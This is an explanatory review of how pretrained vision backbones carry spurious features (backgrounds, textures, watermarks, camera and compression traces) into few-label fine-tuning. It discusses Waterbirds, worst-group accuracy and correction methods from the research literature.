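# Shortcut and spurious features carried from pretrained vision backbones into few-label fine-tuning

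## Pretrained backbones, few-label fine-tuning and spurious features

A pretrained vision backbone is a neural network trained on a large image collection and reused as the starting point for new tasks. Because it already turns photographs into informative numbers, it may need only tens or hundreds of labelled examples to become a classifier for a new purpose. Adapting it with so few labels is called few-label fine-tuning. The method's weakness is that a small set of labels often matches something other than the object the labeller had in mind, such as the background, a texture, a watermark or traces left by a particular camera.

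The standard example uses bird photographs. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, fine-tuned a pretrained backbone called BiT to tell landbirds from waterbirds, starting from 40 labelled images. The images came from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. In its training images, 95% of landbirds appear against land and 95% of waterbirds against water, so 40 images drawn at random contain about two birds on mismatched backgrounds. Tamkin and colleagues tested the classifier on images whose backgrounds carried no information about the bird. They also repeated the experiment with the share of matching backgrounds varied from 50% to 95% and the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds held fixed.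 When the images to label were chosen at random, accuracy fell as that share rose. Nothing else had changed, so the classifier was using the background. Labelling the images on which the model was least confident, instead of random ones, raised average accuracy by 11 points and accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds by 25.

The problem extends beyond birds. In *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) built tasks on which a classifier that relies on an incidental attribute will do badly, and used them to test ten few-label learning methods on three datasets. They describe this reliance as a common fault of few-label classifiers.

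### How a backbone learns

The oldest pretraining method uses class labels. The usual version of ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 1,000 classes, and the network trains to output the correct class for each picture. Any feature that helps separate the classes lowers the training error, whether or not it is part of the object.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses captioned images to train two networks, one for images and one for text. Training adjusts both so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its own caption, and away from the vectors for other images' captions. Captions mention backgrounds, such as beaches and forests, as well as animals. The trained system can do zero-shot classification, which requires no labelled images. The user writes a short description of each class, and the system picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's.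 SigLIP 2 is a later system of the same type with a different training loss.

Meta's DINO family of models is trained without labels or captions. Each photograph is cropped and recoloured in different ways to make several views, and a "student" network learns to reproduce, from one view, the output that a "teacher" network gives for another. The teacher is a slowly moving average of past versions of the student. Anything the views share can help the student match the teacher, including the background, since two crops of a duck on a pond may both show the pond as well as the duck. Another label-free method, MAE (masked autoencoding), hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in, giving background patches the same weight as any others.

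None of these training objectives contains any information about which part of a photograph a later user will care about.

### From representation to classifier

For each image *x*, the backbone computes a list of numbers, *z* = *f*(*x*), called the image's representation. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that Sagawa and colleagues used, produces 2,048 numbers per image. There are two common ways to build a classifier on this representation.

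A linear probe leaves the backbone frozen and fits one weight for each number in the representation *z*. The classifier computes the score *w*·*z* + *b* and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. Training usually chooses *w* and *b* by minimising the average of log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w*·*z* + *b*))) over the labelled images, where *y* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, often with a small penalty on large weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses probes of this kind. A probe can only reweight what the representation already contains. If a direction in *z* tracks the presence of water, putting weight on it makes the prediction depend on water.

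Full fine-tuning adds a new last layer and trains every layer beneath it as well, so the representation can adapt to the new task. For ResNet-50, this means adjusting more than 20 million parameters instead of 2,049, with the same few labels. It is also hard to decide when to stop, since someone with 40 labels can hardly spare any for checking progress. Tamkin and colleagues stopped when the training loss had fallen to 0.1% of its starting value.

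### Intended features, spurious features and shortcuts

The intended feature is the image property that the labeler means to identify, in this case the kind of bird. Many papers call it the core feature. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in some data but is not what the label means. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained classifier relies on. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the data and the meaning of the label, so one can determine this before training. Finding a shortcut requires testing the classifier, ideally on conflicting examples, which are images whose intended and spurious features indicate different labels, such as a waterbird on land.

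Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture, every moon was at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. Three rules therefore fit all the training data, a condition called task ambiguity: the network could classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. It learned to use position and did very well on new pictures with the same layout, so an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training set, would not have exposed the shortcut. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to chance.

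Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of error, calls a correlated feature "spurious" only once the classifier treats it as a feature of the class, which is the narrower idea of a shortcut. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label yet associated with it. Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, because in the Waterbirds training set the background alone predicts the label 95% of the time. The definition works only if "non-predictive" refers to some wider population of images, which somebody has to choose.

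### When context is evidence

Whether water is a spurious feature is less clear than it seems. Ducks and gulls do live near water, so water would predict the correct label in nearly every real photograph.

A water background is spurious by the definition above, because Sagawa and colleagues assigned the label by species, and a gull pictured in a bamboo forest is still labelled a waterbird. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set, and 95% of them appear on water, compared with 5% of landbirds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bird on a water background is a waterbird is (0.23 × 0.95) / (0.23 × 0.95 + 0.77 × 0.05), or about 85%. It would be foolish to ignore that evidence when identifying a blurred bird over the sea. A spurious feature can therefore be highly informative, and calling it spurious does not by itself show that a classifier errs in using it.

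Statisticians have long called any non-causal correlation spurious, but such a correlation can still predict well. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet one could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness for as long as the moon exists. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal test, which appeared in 12 of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined. The other papers that gave a reason objected to a correlation because it would fail on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was not what a person would use (53), and some gave more than one reason. The most common objection is incomplete, because no correlation holds under every possible change of circumstances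 and, as Bell and Wang note, authors rarely specify which new data they mean.

Context seems to be legitimate evidence when the correlation holds where the classifier will be used and a plainly visible object can override it. People roughly meet the second condition. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but change their answers much less than a network does when the surroundings are removed. They also cite a network that labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". *Spawrious* uses the same criterion, counting a spurious feature as harmful when it is enough to trigger the class with no object in the picture.

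The purpose of the classifier matters too. An ornithologist who wants to know whether gulls are moving inland needs correct answers on exactly the photographs where the habitat is misleading. Geirhos and colleagues and Bell and Wang both discuss a well-known pneumonia detector that learned to recognise the hospital from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, then used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help predict the disease. The rate is real information, but it was no use on scans from other hospitals, and a doctor who wants the lungs assessed already knows which hospital she works in.

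Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so no analysis of the images alone can sort their features into intended and spurious ones. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a man holding up a tench. The man is irrelevant only because ImageNet has a class for the fish and none for anglers. If the same picture were labeled "fishing trip", he would be part of the intended feature. A feature inside the object's outline can also mislead a network that relies on it alone. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Skin does belong to the elephant, but it is only part of what makes something an elephant.

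### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds avoids most of this difficulty by fixing the intended feature in advance. Sagawa and colleagues built it from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, with an exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Water scenes show the ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images.

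Two bird types and two background types make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues reported the group size of 56 in the table, and the other sizes are calculated from the percentages.

| Group | Bird and background | Training images | Share of that kind of bird in training | Share at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | match | about 3,500 | 95% | 50% |
| Landbird on water | conflict | about 185 | 5% | 50% |
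| Waterbird on water | match | about 1,050 | 95% | 50% |
| Waterbird on land | conflict | 56 | 5% | 50% |

The test set has balanced backgrounds, which gives enough conflicting examples to measure accuracy in each group. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, where 95% of backgrounds match the bird, instead of taking a plain average over the test set. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on this measure while getting every conflicting example wrong.

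This is why papers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier handles worst, alongside the average. A classifier that uses only the background scores 0% on the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all 4,795 images until it classified every one correctly, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. After a single pass through the training data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give. The model was trained on thousands of labels, so having many labels does not fix the problem if nearly all of them agree with the background.

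Low worst-group accuracy can reflect class imbalance as well as reliance on the background. Landbirds make up 77% of the training set, so a classifier that defaults to "landbird" when uncertain will also fail on waterbirds on land, even if it ignores the background. Comparing accuracy on waterbirds on land with accuracy on waterbirds on water separates the two explanations. The average accuracies from Tamkin and colleagues and from Sagawa and colleagues are also not directly comparable, because only Tamkin and colleagues computed theirs on balanced images.

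Much about the dataset is artificial. It places gulls in bamboo forests, where they are not found, and the cut-out birds keep the lighting of their original photographs. The dataset's designers chose the 95% figure. The researchers know the only spurious feature, which has two values, though these are not cleanly separated, since some lake scenes show a good deal of shore. The validation set is balanced like the test set, which makes it easier to tune a method for the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this balance is not typical of real applications.

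Some of the labels are also wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that several landbirds are labeled as waterbirds because of similarities between species names. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) uses a task built on Waterbirds, and the task's list of seabirds includes the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee, all land-dwelling songbirds. A text search for "tern" probably also matched "Western" and "Eastern", though this is inferred from the names.

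The effect may be weaker in unedited photographs. Tamkin and colleagues assembled 8,638 of them for a person-detection task. In training, 90% of the pictures with people contained a building, and 90% of those without people contained a tree. Labelling the least certain images gained only 2 points, compared with 11 on Waterbirds. The correlation was also weaker than in Waterbirds, so the pasting of birds onto backgrounds in that dataset may not account for the whole difference.

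### Where the correlation comes from

A fine-tuned classifier may use the background because of its pretraining data, which is easy to confuse with a correlation in the labelled images. Bell and Wang cite the example of ImageNet's insect pictures, which often contain flowers. A backbone pretrained on these pictures may treat flowers as a sign of insects before anyone has labelled images for the new task. If that association remains in the fine-tuned model, it is called bias transfer.

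Someone who photographs waterbirds at one lake and landbirds in one garden creates a correlation between bird type and background in the labelled images, regardless of what the backbone learned earlier. With very few images, such a correlation can also arise by chance. Collecting a better set of labelled images removes this correlation but not the one in the pretraining data.

A representation may also contain a feature that isn't correlated with anything. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) made 300,000 images by pasting randomly chosen objects onto randomly chosen scenes, so that no object was correlated with any background. They compared the representation of each composite with the sum of the representations of the object alone and the scene alone. On a scale where 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and with networks of similar design, SigLIP 2 scored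 0.91, CLIP 0.82, backbones trained on class labels 0.72 to 0.75, and DINOv2 0.66. An image's representation is therefore close to the sum of its object and background representations, particularly in the caption-trained backbones (SigLIP 2 and CLIP), even when the pairing is random.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it appears, because a backbone could encode the background fully and still score low if it combined background and object non-additively. Zaazou and Thomas also note that the vectors of natural images lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have somewhat similar vectors. Encoding the background does no harm until training on labels leads a classifier to use it. How strongly the classifier then relies on the background depends partly on the feature's availability, meaning how easily the classifier can extract it.

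Zero-shot classification helps distinguish these causes because it uses no labelled images from the new task. Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP, given only descriptions of the two classes, scored 74.5% on average on Waterbirds and 51.3% on the worst group. A correlation among fine-tuning labels therefore cannot explain the gap. Pretraining may explain it, or the descriptions may have suited one kind of bird better than the other.

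## What pretrained representations encode besides the object

CLIP's errors on Waterbirds suggest that pretraining alone can lead a model to associate a class with its usual background. Backgrounds are the easiest cue to study because a researcher can remove the object from an image and test the model on what remains. Textures, watermarks and the traces left by cameras and file compression require other methods, and a backbone may be robust to one of these cues but not another.

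### Backgrounds

Image backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the object's class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and made several altered versions of each picture, including one that covered the object with pieces of its own background. Networks trained only on background pictures still classified 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

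Xiao and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks use background information by pasting each object onto a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. Both versions are edited the same way, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the background's class and not the editing. A ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6 points. The same architecture trained only on the nine classes scored 89.9% and 75.6%, a gap of more than 14 points. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the larger number of images or the finer classes explained the pretrained network's smaller gap, and found no support for either explanation.

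Some backgrounds cause far more errors than average. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made it predict "insect" for about half of the objects from other classes. These figures come from a search for the worst backgrounds, so they are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in ordinary photographs.

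The experiment also shows that a normally trained network learns to use backgrounds because they correlate with labels in the training images, not because of something peculiar to its design. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on the pictures with random-class backgrounds, which removes this correlation. That network scored only 15% on pictures without an object, close to guessing. When backgrounds were random, it was 17 points more accurate than a normally trained network, but it lost some accuracy on unedited pictures.

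In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 pretrained networks on backgrounds that mismatch the object to varying degrees, instead of comparing only matching and random backgrounds. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with image-editing software under human supervision, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They graded each mismatch by the distance between the class of the new object and the class of the erased one. They computed this distance from the last layers of ten ImageNet classifiers, which hold one weight vector *u* per class. The distance between classes *i* and *j* in one classifier is 1 − cos(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ), and the final distance is the average over the ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. By this measure, two kinds of bird are close together, while a bird and a television are far apart.

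All 35 networks lost accuracy as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the nearest and farthest pairings. Part of this drop arose because some cutouts are harder to recognise than others. After Bersch and colleagues controlled for the individual cutout, its size, its position and the scene, about two-thirds of the trend remained. Distances from linear probes on DINO, DINOv2 and MAE gave the same decline, while distances from CLIP's text encoder or from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, gave different curves. Recognition therefore seems to suffer when the background belongs to a visually different class, which is not quite the same as a background that makes no sense. Some scenes, mostly those with rooms, roads or other human surroundings, had the opposite effect.

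Bersch and colleagues also tested the object and the background of each picture separately. Given only the background, six representative networks identified the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, compared with about 3% expected by chance. When the objects were pasted onto black, white or random noise, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points, so the object provides most of the evidence but the background adds to it.

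BEiT and ConvNeXt, two families of recent image networks, scored highest on empty scenes. CLIP and older convolutional networks scored lower. CLIP's lower score is weak evidence that it does not rely on backgrounds, because its accuracy was also much lower when the object was present, and it lost accuracy with distance as the others did.

The 35 networks include no DINO model, but Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared DINO with MAE and with training on class labels, using the same vision transformer architecture for all three. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, here 196 of them, and can process the picture with any patch left out. Kang and colleagues removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the average fall for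 patches outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for patches inside it. A ratio of 1 would mean that a patch outside the box mattered as much, on average, as a patch inside it. On 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three networks classified correctly, the ratio was 0.33 for DINO, 0.54 for training on class labels and 0.61 for MAE. MAE's high ratio fits its training task, which gives background patches equal weight.

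DINO's lead is less secure than these averages suggest. On pictures that at least one network got wrong, the three ratios lay between 0.44 and 0.51. The method also suits compact cues better than large ones, because a lake covers dozens of patches and removing one leaves most of it visible. When the object is tiny, DINO relies on the surroundings as the other networks do. For pictures of ping-pong balls, Kang and colleagues compared the most influential patch outside the box with the most influential one inside. The outside patch mattered more than three times as much for the label-trained network and for MAE, and almost five times as much for DINO. A ball that fills one patch provides little information, and the players and the table are good evidence for the label.

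### Textures

The cat with elephant skin belongs to a set of pictures that Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues built for a 2019 paper on texture bias. As *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the set, it has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, each combining the shape from one of 160 pictures with the texture from one of 48 others. A method called style transfer does the combining. If a network names the shape's class *n*ₛ times and the texture's class *n*ₜ times, its shape bias is *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ). Answers that match neither cue drop out of the calculation. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture, whereas people mostly named the shape. (A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, applies the same small filters all over the image.)

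Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced the networks' preference for texture mainly to augmentation, the random changes that training makes to each picture. Blurring pictures during training, for instance, shifted networks towards shape. Changing the training objective or the architecture had only small effects, although many readers had taken earlier results to mean that the preference was built into the architecture.

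Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test itself. The texture also brings colours and small pieces of outline into each picture, so a "texture" answer may rest on those. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

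They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys shape but keeps texture. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 pictures in 16 classes. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of each observer's original accuracy that remained.

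| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but their test suppresses shape more strongly than texture. On ImageNet pictures, they measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy to the shuffle. Shuffling also creates straight edges that natural pictures don't have, and the researchers acknowledge that such artefacts may cause some of the accuracy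 loss.

Comparisons within a single column avoid this problem because every observer in it faced the same treatment. After the finest shuffle, ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy with basic training and 62% with a modern recipe, which is good evidence against a fixed bias in convolutional networks. Architecture may still matter, because two compact networks, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy. CLIP came closest to people on both shuffles and on smoothed texture, and second closest, after EfficientNet, with the colour removed.

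When shape and texture point to different classes, older ImageNet networks classify by texture more often than people do, but this bias does not appear to be inherent to convolution. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes between which cue determines the answer in such conflicts and how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. It also notes that a network's inner layers can hold shape information even when its output follows texture. For someone reusing a backbone, this matters more than the dispute over texture bias, because a new classifier can use either cue if the representation contains both.

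Texture alone is enough to classify some images correctly, so pretraining can reward networks for keeping it. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at a time, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. In other domains, texture often defines the class. Networks that the researchers trained on aerial and satellite images lost a lot of accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture, as expected when the classes include fields and residential areas. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

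### Watermarks

The best-known example of a watermark that correlates with a class is in ImageNet, where many "carton" pictures carry one, so a network that detects it makes fewer training errors. Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied such shortcuts in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) and found that training a network not to use one shortcut can make it rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) links this effect to partial coverage, because real pictures contain several shortcuts and any set of pictures edited to counter them addresses only some.

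Watermarks occupy few patches, so averaging over everything outside the object's bounding box would dilute their influence. Kang and colleagues therefore used the version of their ratio that compares the single most influential patch outside the box with the single most influential patch inside it. Among the ImageNet images with high ratios, they found several in which the influential patches lay on a watermark and not on the object. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

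Pretraining without labels may not remove the problem, which Kauffmann and colleagues raised for such models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. A watermark that covers a whole photograph appears in every crop, which would help a DINO student match its teacher. MAE also has to fill in watermarked patches.

Researchers can measure reliance on watermarks more exactly if they add the marks themselves. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) did this with chest X-rays, giving each of five diagnostic labels its own symbol. In training, 81% of the images carried the symbols of the labels that applied, 9% carried the symbols of the labels that did not, and 10% had none. One test set put a label's symbol on every X-ray from a patient with the condition, and another put it on every X-ray from a patient without it. A classifier that relies on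 the symbol will do very well on the first set and very badly on the second, while one that relies on the lungs will do about equally well on both. The paper concludes that pretraining on images together with text reduced reliance on the symbols. This result applies to visible marks, and caption-trained backbones do much worse on cues that people cannot see.

### Camera and processing traces

A digital photograph records how it was made as well as what it shows. The sensor, lens and camera software all affect the pixels, as does any later resizing, sharpening or compression. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, and the loss is hard to see at ordinary quality settings.

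In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 backbones encode how a picture was processed. They processed ImageNet pictures with different settings and trained a linear probe on each backbone to predict the setting. With the best caption-trained backbones, the probe predicted the level of JPEG compression (out of six), sharpening (out of three) and resizing (out of three) with more than 80% accuracy. Some label-trained networks, mainly ConvNeXt models, also scored high. Self-supervised backbones, which learn from unlabelled pictures, generally scored lowest.

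Camera prediction is harder to interpret, since people may photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for a network to recognise objects. Using only the remaining border, a linear classifier identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained backbone and more than 30% with some, while no self-supervised backbone reached 30%. Guessing among the nine makers would be right 11% of the time.

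The traces also interfered with recognition. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one picture of a pair, a backbone had to find the other among many photographs by comparing representations. The task was easy when the query and the wrong candidates came from different types of camera. When they came from the same type, one backbone fell from nearly perfect to below 85%. Its representations of two different scenes taken with phones could be more similar than its representations of one scene taken with a phone and an older camera. All 47 backbones did worse in this condition, and the caption-trained ones declined the most.

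Many of the same researchers looked for the cause a year later. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, propose that backbones keep these traces because the traces help them predict labels and captions during pretraining. They use three measures:

- **Metadata prediction** is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the camera or processing setting.
- **Semantic prediction** is the accuracy with which the representation gives the object's class. A picture receives the class most common among the training pictures whose vectors are closest to its own.
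- **Semantic prediction distraction** is the amount by which a trace changes that accuracy. Suppose the test picture shows a duck. In one condition the training pictures of ducks have the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all other classes have a different one. In the other condition the assignment is reversed. The distraction is the absolute difference |*A*₁ − *A*₂| between the two accuracies. For cameras, it is the difference between the two conditions of the paired-photograph test.

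They first measured how strongly the existing JPEG settings of ImageNet's pictures are associated with class, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. V was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Both values are small, and part of each may be noise. With so many classes, chance alone would give a V of roughly 0.03 in ImageNet-1k and 0.04 in ImageNet-21k unless the estimate corrects for it. The association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k after subtracting these chance values.

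Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about image processing and cameras than networks of the same design pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and this information interfered more with their predictions. This fits the hypothesis but does not establish it, because the two datasets also differ in size and variety, and the training recipes differed.

Stojnić and colleagues removed those differences in a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings, assigned one at random to each ImageNet class, and recompressed the whole training set. Each picture received its class's setting with probability *p* and a random one otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each version. With *p* at zero, JPEG settings were almost impossible to predict from the representation, and harder to predict than after training on the original ImageNet. As *p* rose, metadata prediction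 improved and distraction increased. At high values, the network became worse at classifying ordinary test pictures and better at classifying pictures whose compression followed the training pattern. The settings ranged only from quality 75 to quality 95, so the network had learned a shortcut from compression differences that few people would notice.

Networks that had learned to use JPEG settings also encoded more information about resizing, the camera's maker and the lens aperture, though the experiment had not tied any of these to the classes. The researchers infer that training on one trace makes a network attend to fine pixel detail in general. They found similar results with vision transformers, and also when they resized the pictures by class instead of recompressing them.

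Topic and camera data are naturally correlated in captioned photographs. About 40 million pictures in Re-LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images, retain their camera metadata. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and that pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. They then selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures each, with correlations between topic and camera data (Cramér's V) of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained networks on each set using CLIP's method. Camera type interfered more with the networks trained on the most correlated set than with the others. Metadata prediction showed no such clear pattern.

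These experiments explain why caption-trained and label-trained backbones pick up traces, but not why DINO models pick up fewer. Stojnić and colleagues argue that a correlation between camera and subject is less useful when there are no labels or captions to predict. Ramos and colleagues point to augmentation, since self-supervised training recolours and blurs pictures much more than CLIP's training does. To test this, Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet labels with DINOv2's augmentations (random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale). Traces declined although the labels were unchanged, so augmentation accounts for at least part of the difference.

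The same paper offers a correction for backbones that someone else has trained. It adds one linear layer *f* on top of the frozen backbone and trains it against a linear classifier *h* that predicts the JPEG setting from *f*'s output. Training alternates ten times between two steps. The first step updates *h* while *f* stays fixed. The second updates *f* while *h* stays fixed, so that *h* gives every setting the same probability and the vectors for pictures with the same setting move apart. A further loss term keeps the new vectors close to the old ones.

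| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | No correction | Augmentations | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting predicted (chance 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing predicted (chance 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera maker predicted (chance 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Object class predicted | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Distraction by JPEG setting, in points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
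| Distraction by resizing, in points | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type, in points | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Training *f* against JPEG settings alone also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with Li and colleagues' finding that suppressing one shortcut strengthens others. A watermark and a background share no common signal, but compression, resizing and camera type may all show up in the same fine pixel detail. If they do, a layer that suppresses one also suppresses the others, and the two results are compatible.

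On CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and other published backbones, the added layer reduced sensitivity to traces and maintained or slightly improved object recognition. It also often improved results on unusual test pictures, especially for the backbones with the strongest traces, though it sometimes worsened them for DINOv2. The augmented ResNet-50 improved from 26.4% to 30.0% on a test set of sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The loss of camera traces may not fully explain these gains, because greyscale and blurred training pictures also look somewhat more like sketches.

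Traces are sometimes useful. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to them were also better at telling computer-generated pictures from photographs, and they suggest that this sensitivity is why CLIP is good at the task.

In medical imaging, these traces can become shortcuts. A model can identify the hospital from a scanner's signature, as the pneumonia detector did from the metal token. By the same reasoning that applies to cameras and web captions, a backbone pretrained on tissue slides from several hospitals probably encodes which hospital each slide came from. This is an inference, because the 47 backbones that Ramos and colleagues studied were all general-purpose. In a related example from mammography, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained transformers to classify breast masses, and in some images the patches that most influenced the classification lay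 outside the breast.

No pretraining method is best on every cue. CLIP resembled people most closely when Burgert and colleagues weakened shape or texture cues, but caption-trained backbones like CLIP carry the strongest camera traces. DINO models carry weaker traces and, in the comparison by Kang and colleagues, relied less on surroundings than MAE or a label-trained network. The safest backbone for a task therefore depends on which cue is likely to correlate with its labels. If all the positive examples come from one camera, a DINO model seems a better choice than a caption-trained one.

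### Encoded cues and cues that change predictions

Most of these findings rest on one of two kinds of test. The first trains a linear classifier to predict a property of the image, such as its JPEG setting, from the representation. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains that information, but the classifier has learned from many images labelled with the setting, and those labels aren't provided when the task is to recognise birds. The second test swaps the background or camera. If a classifier's answer changes, that particular classifier uses the cue.

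How well metadata can be predicted from a representation does not always match how much it distracts from object recognition. In the experiment on captioned photographs, stronger correlations clearly increased distraction, while metadata prediction followed no clear pattern. With both corrections, the JPEG setting could still be predicted from the ResNet-50 24.7% of the time, well above chance, although it now changed object recognition by only 0.3 points. Metadata encoding also varies with depth in the network. Stojnić and colleagues could predict JPEG settings from the second of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers regardless of how they had trained it. The information faded in later blocks after normal training but kept growing after training with strong JPEG correlations.

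A representation can also contain information about the object that doesn't determine the network's answer. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer patch by patch and found pictures in which many patches indicated the correct object but the network's overall answer was wrong. Using the patches to re-rank the network's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though they measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the method. Such mismatches account for only some of the failures, since most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds occurred where few patches indicated the correct object.

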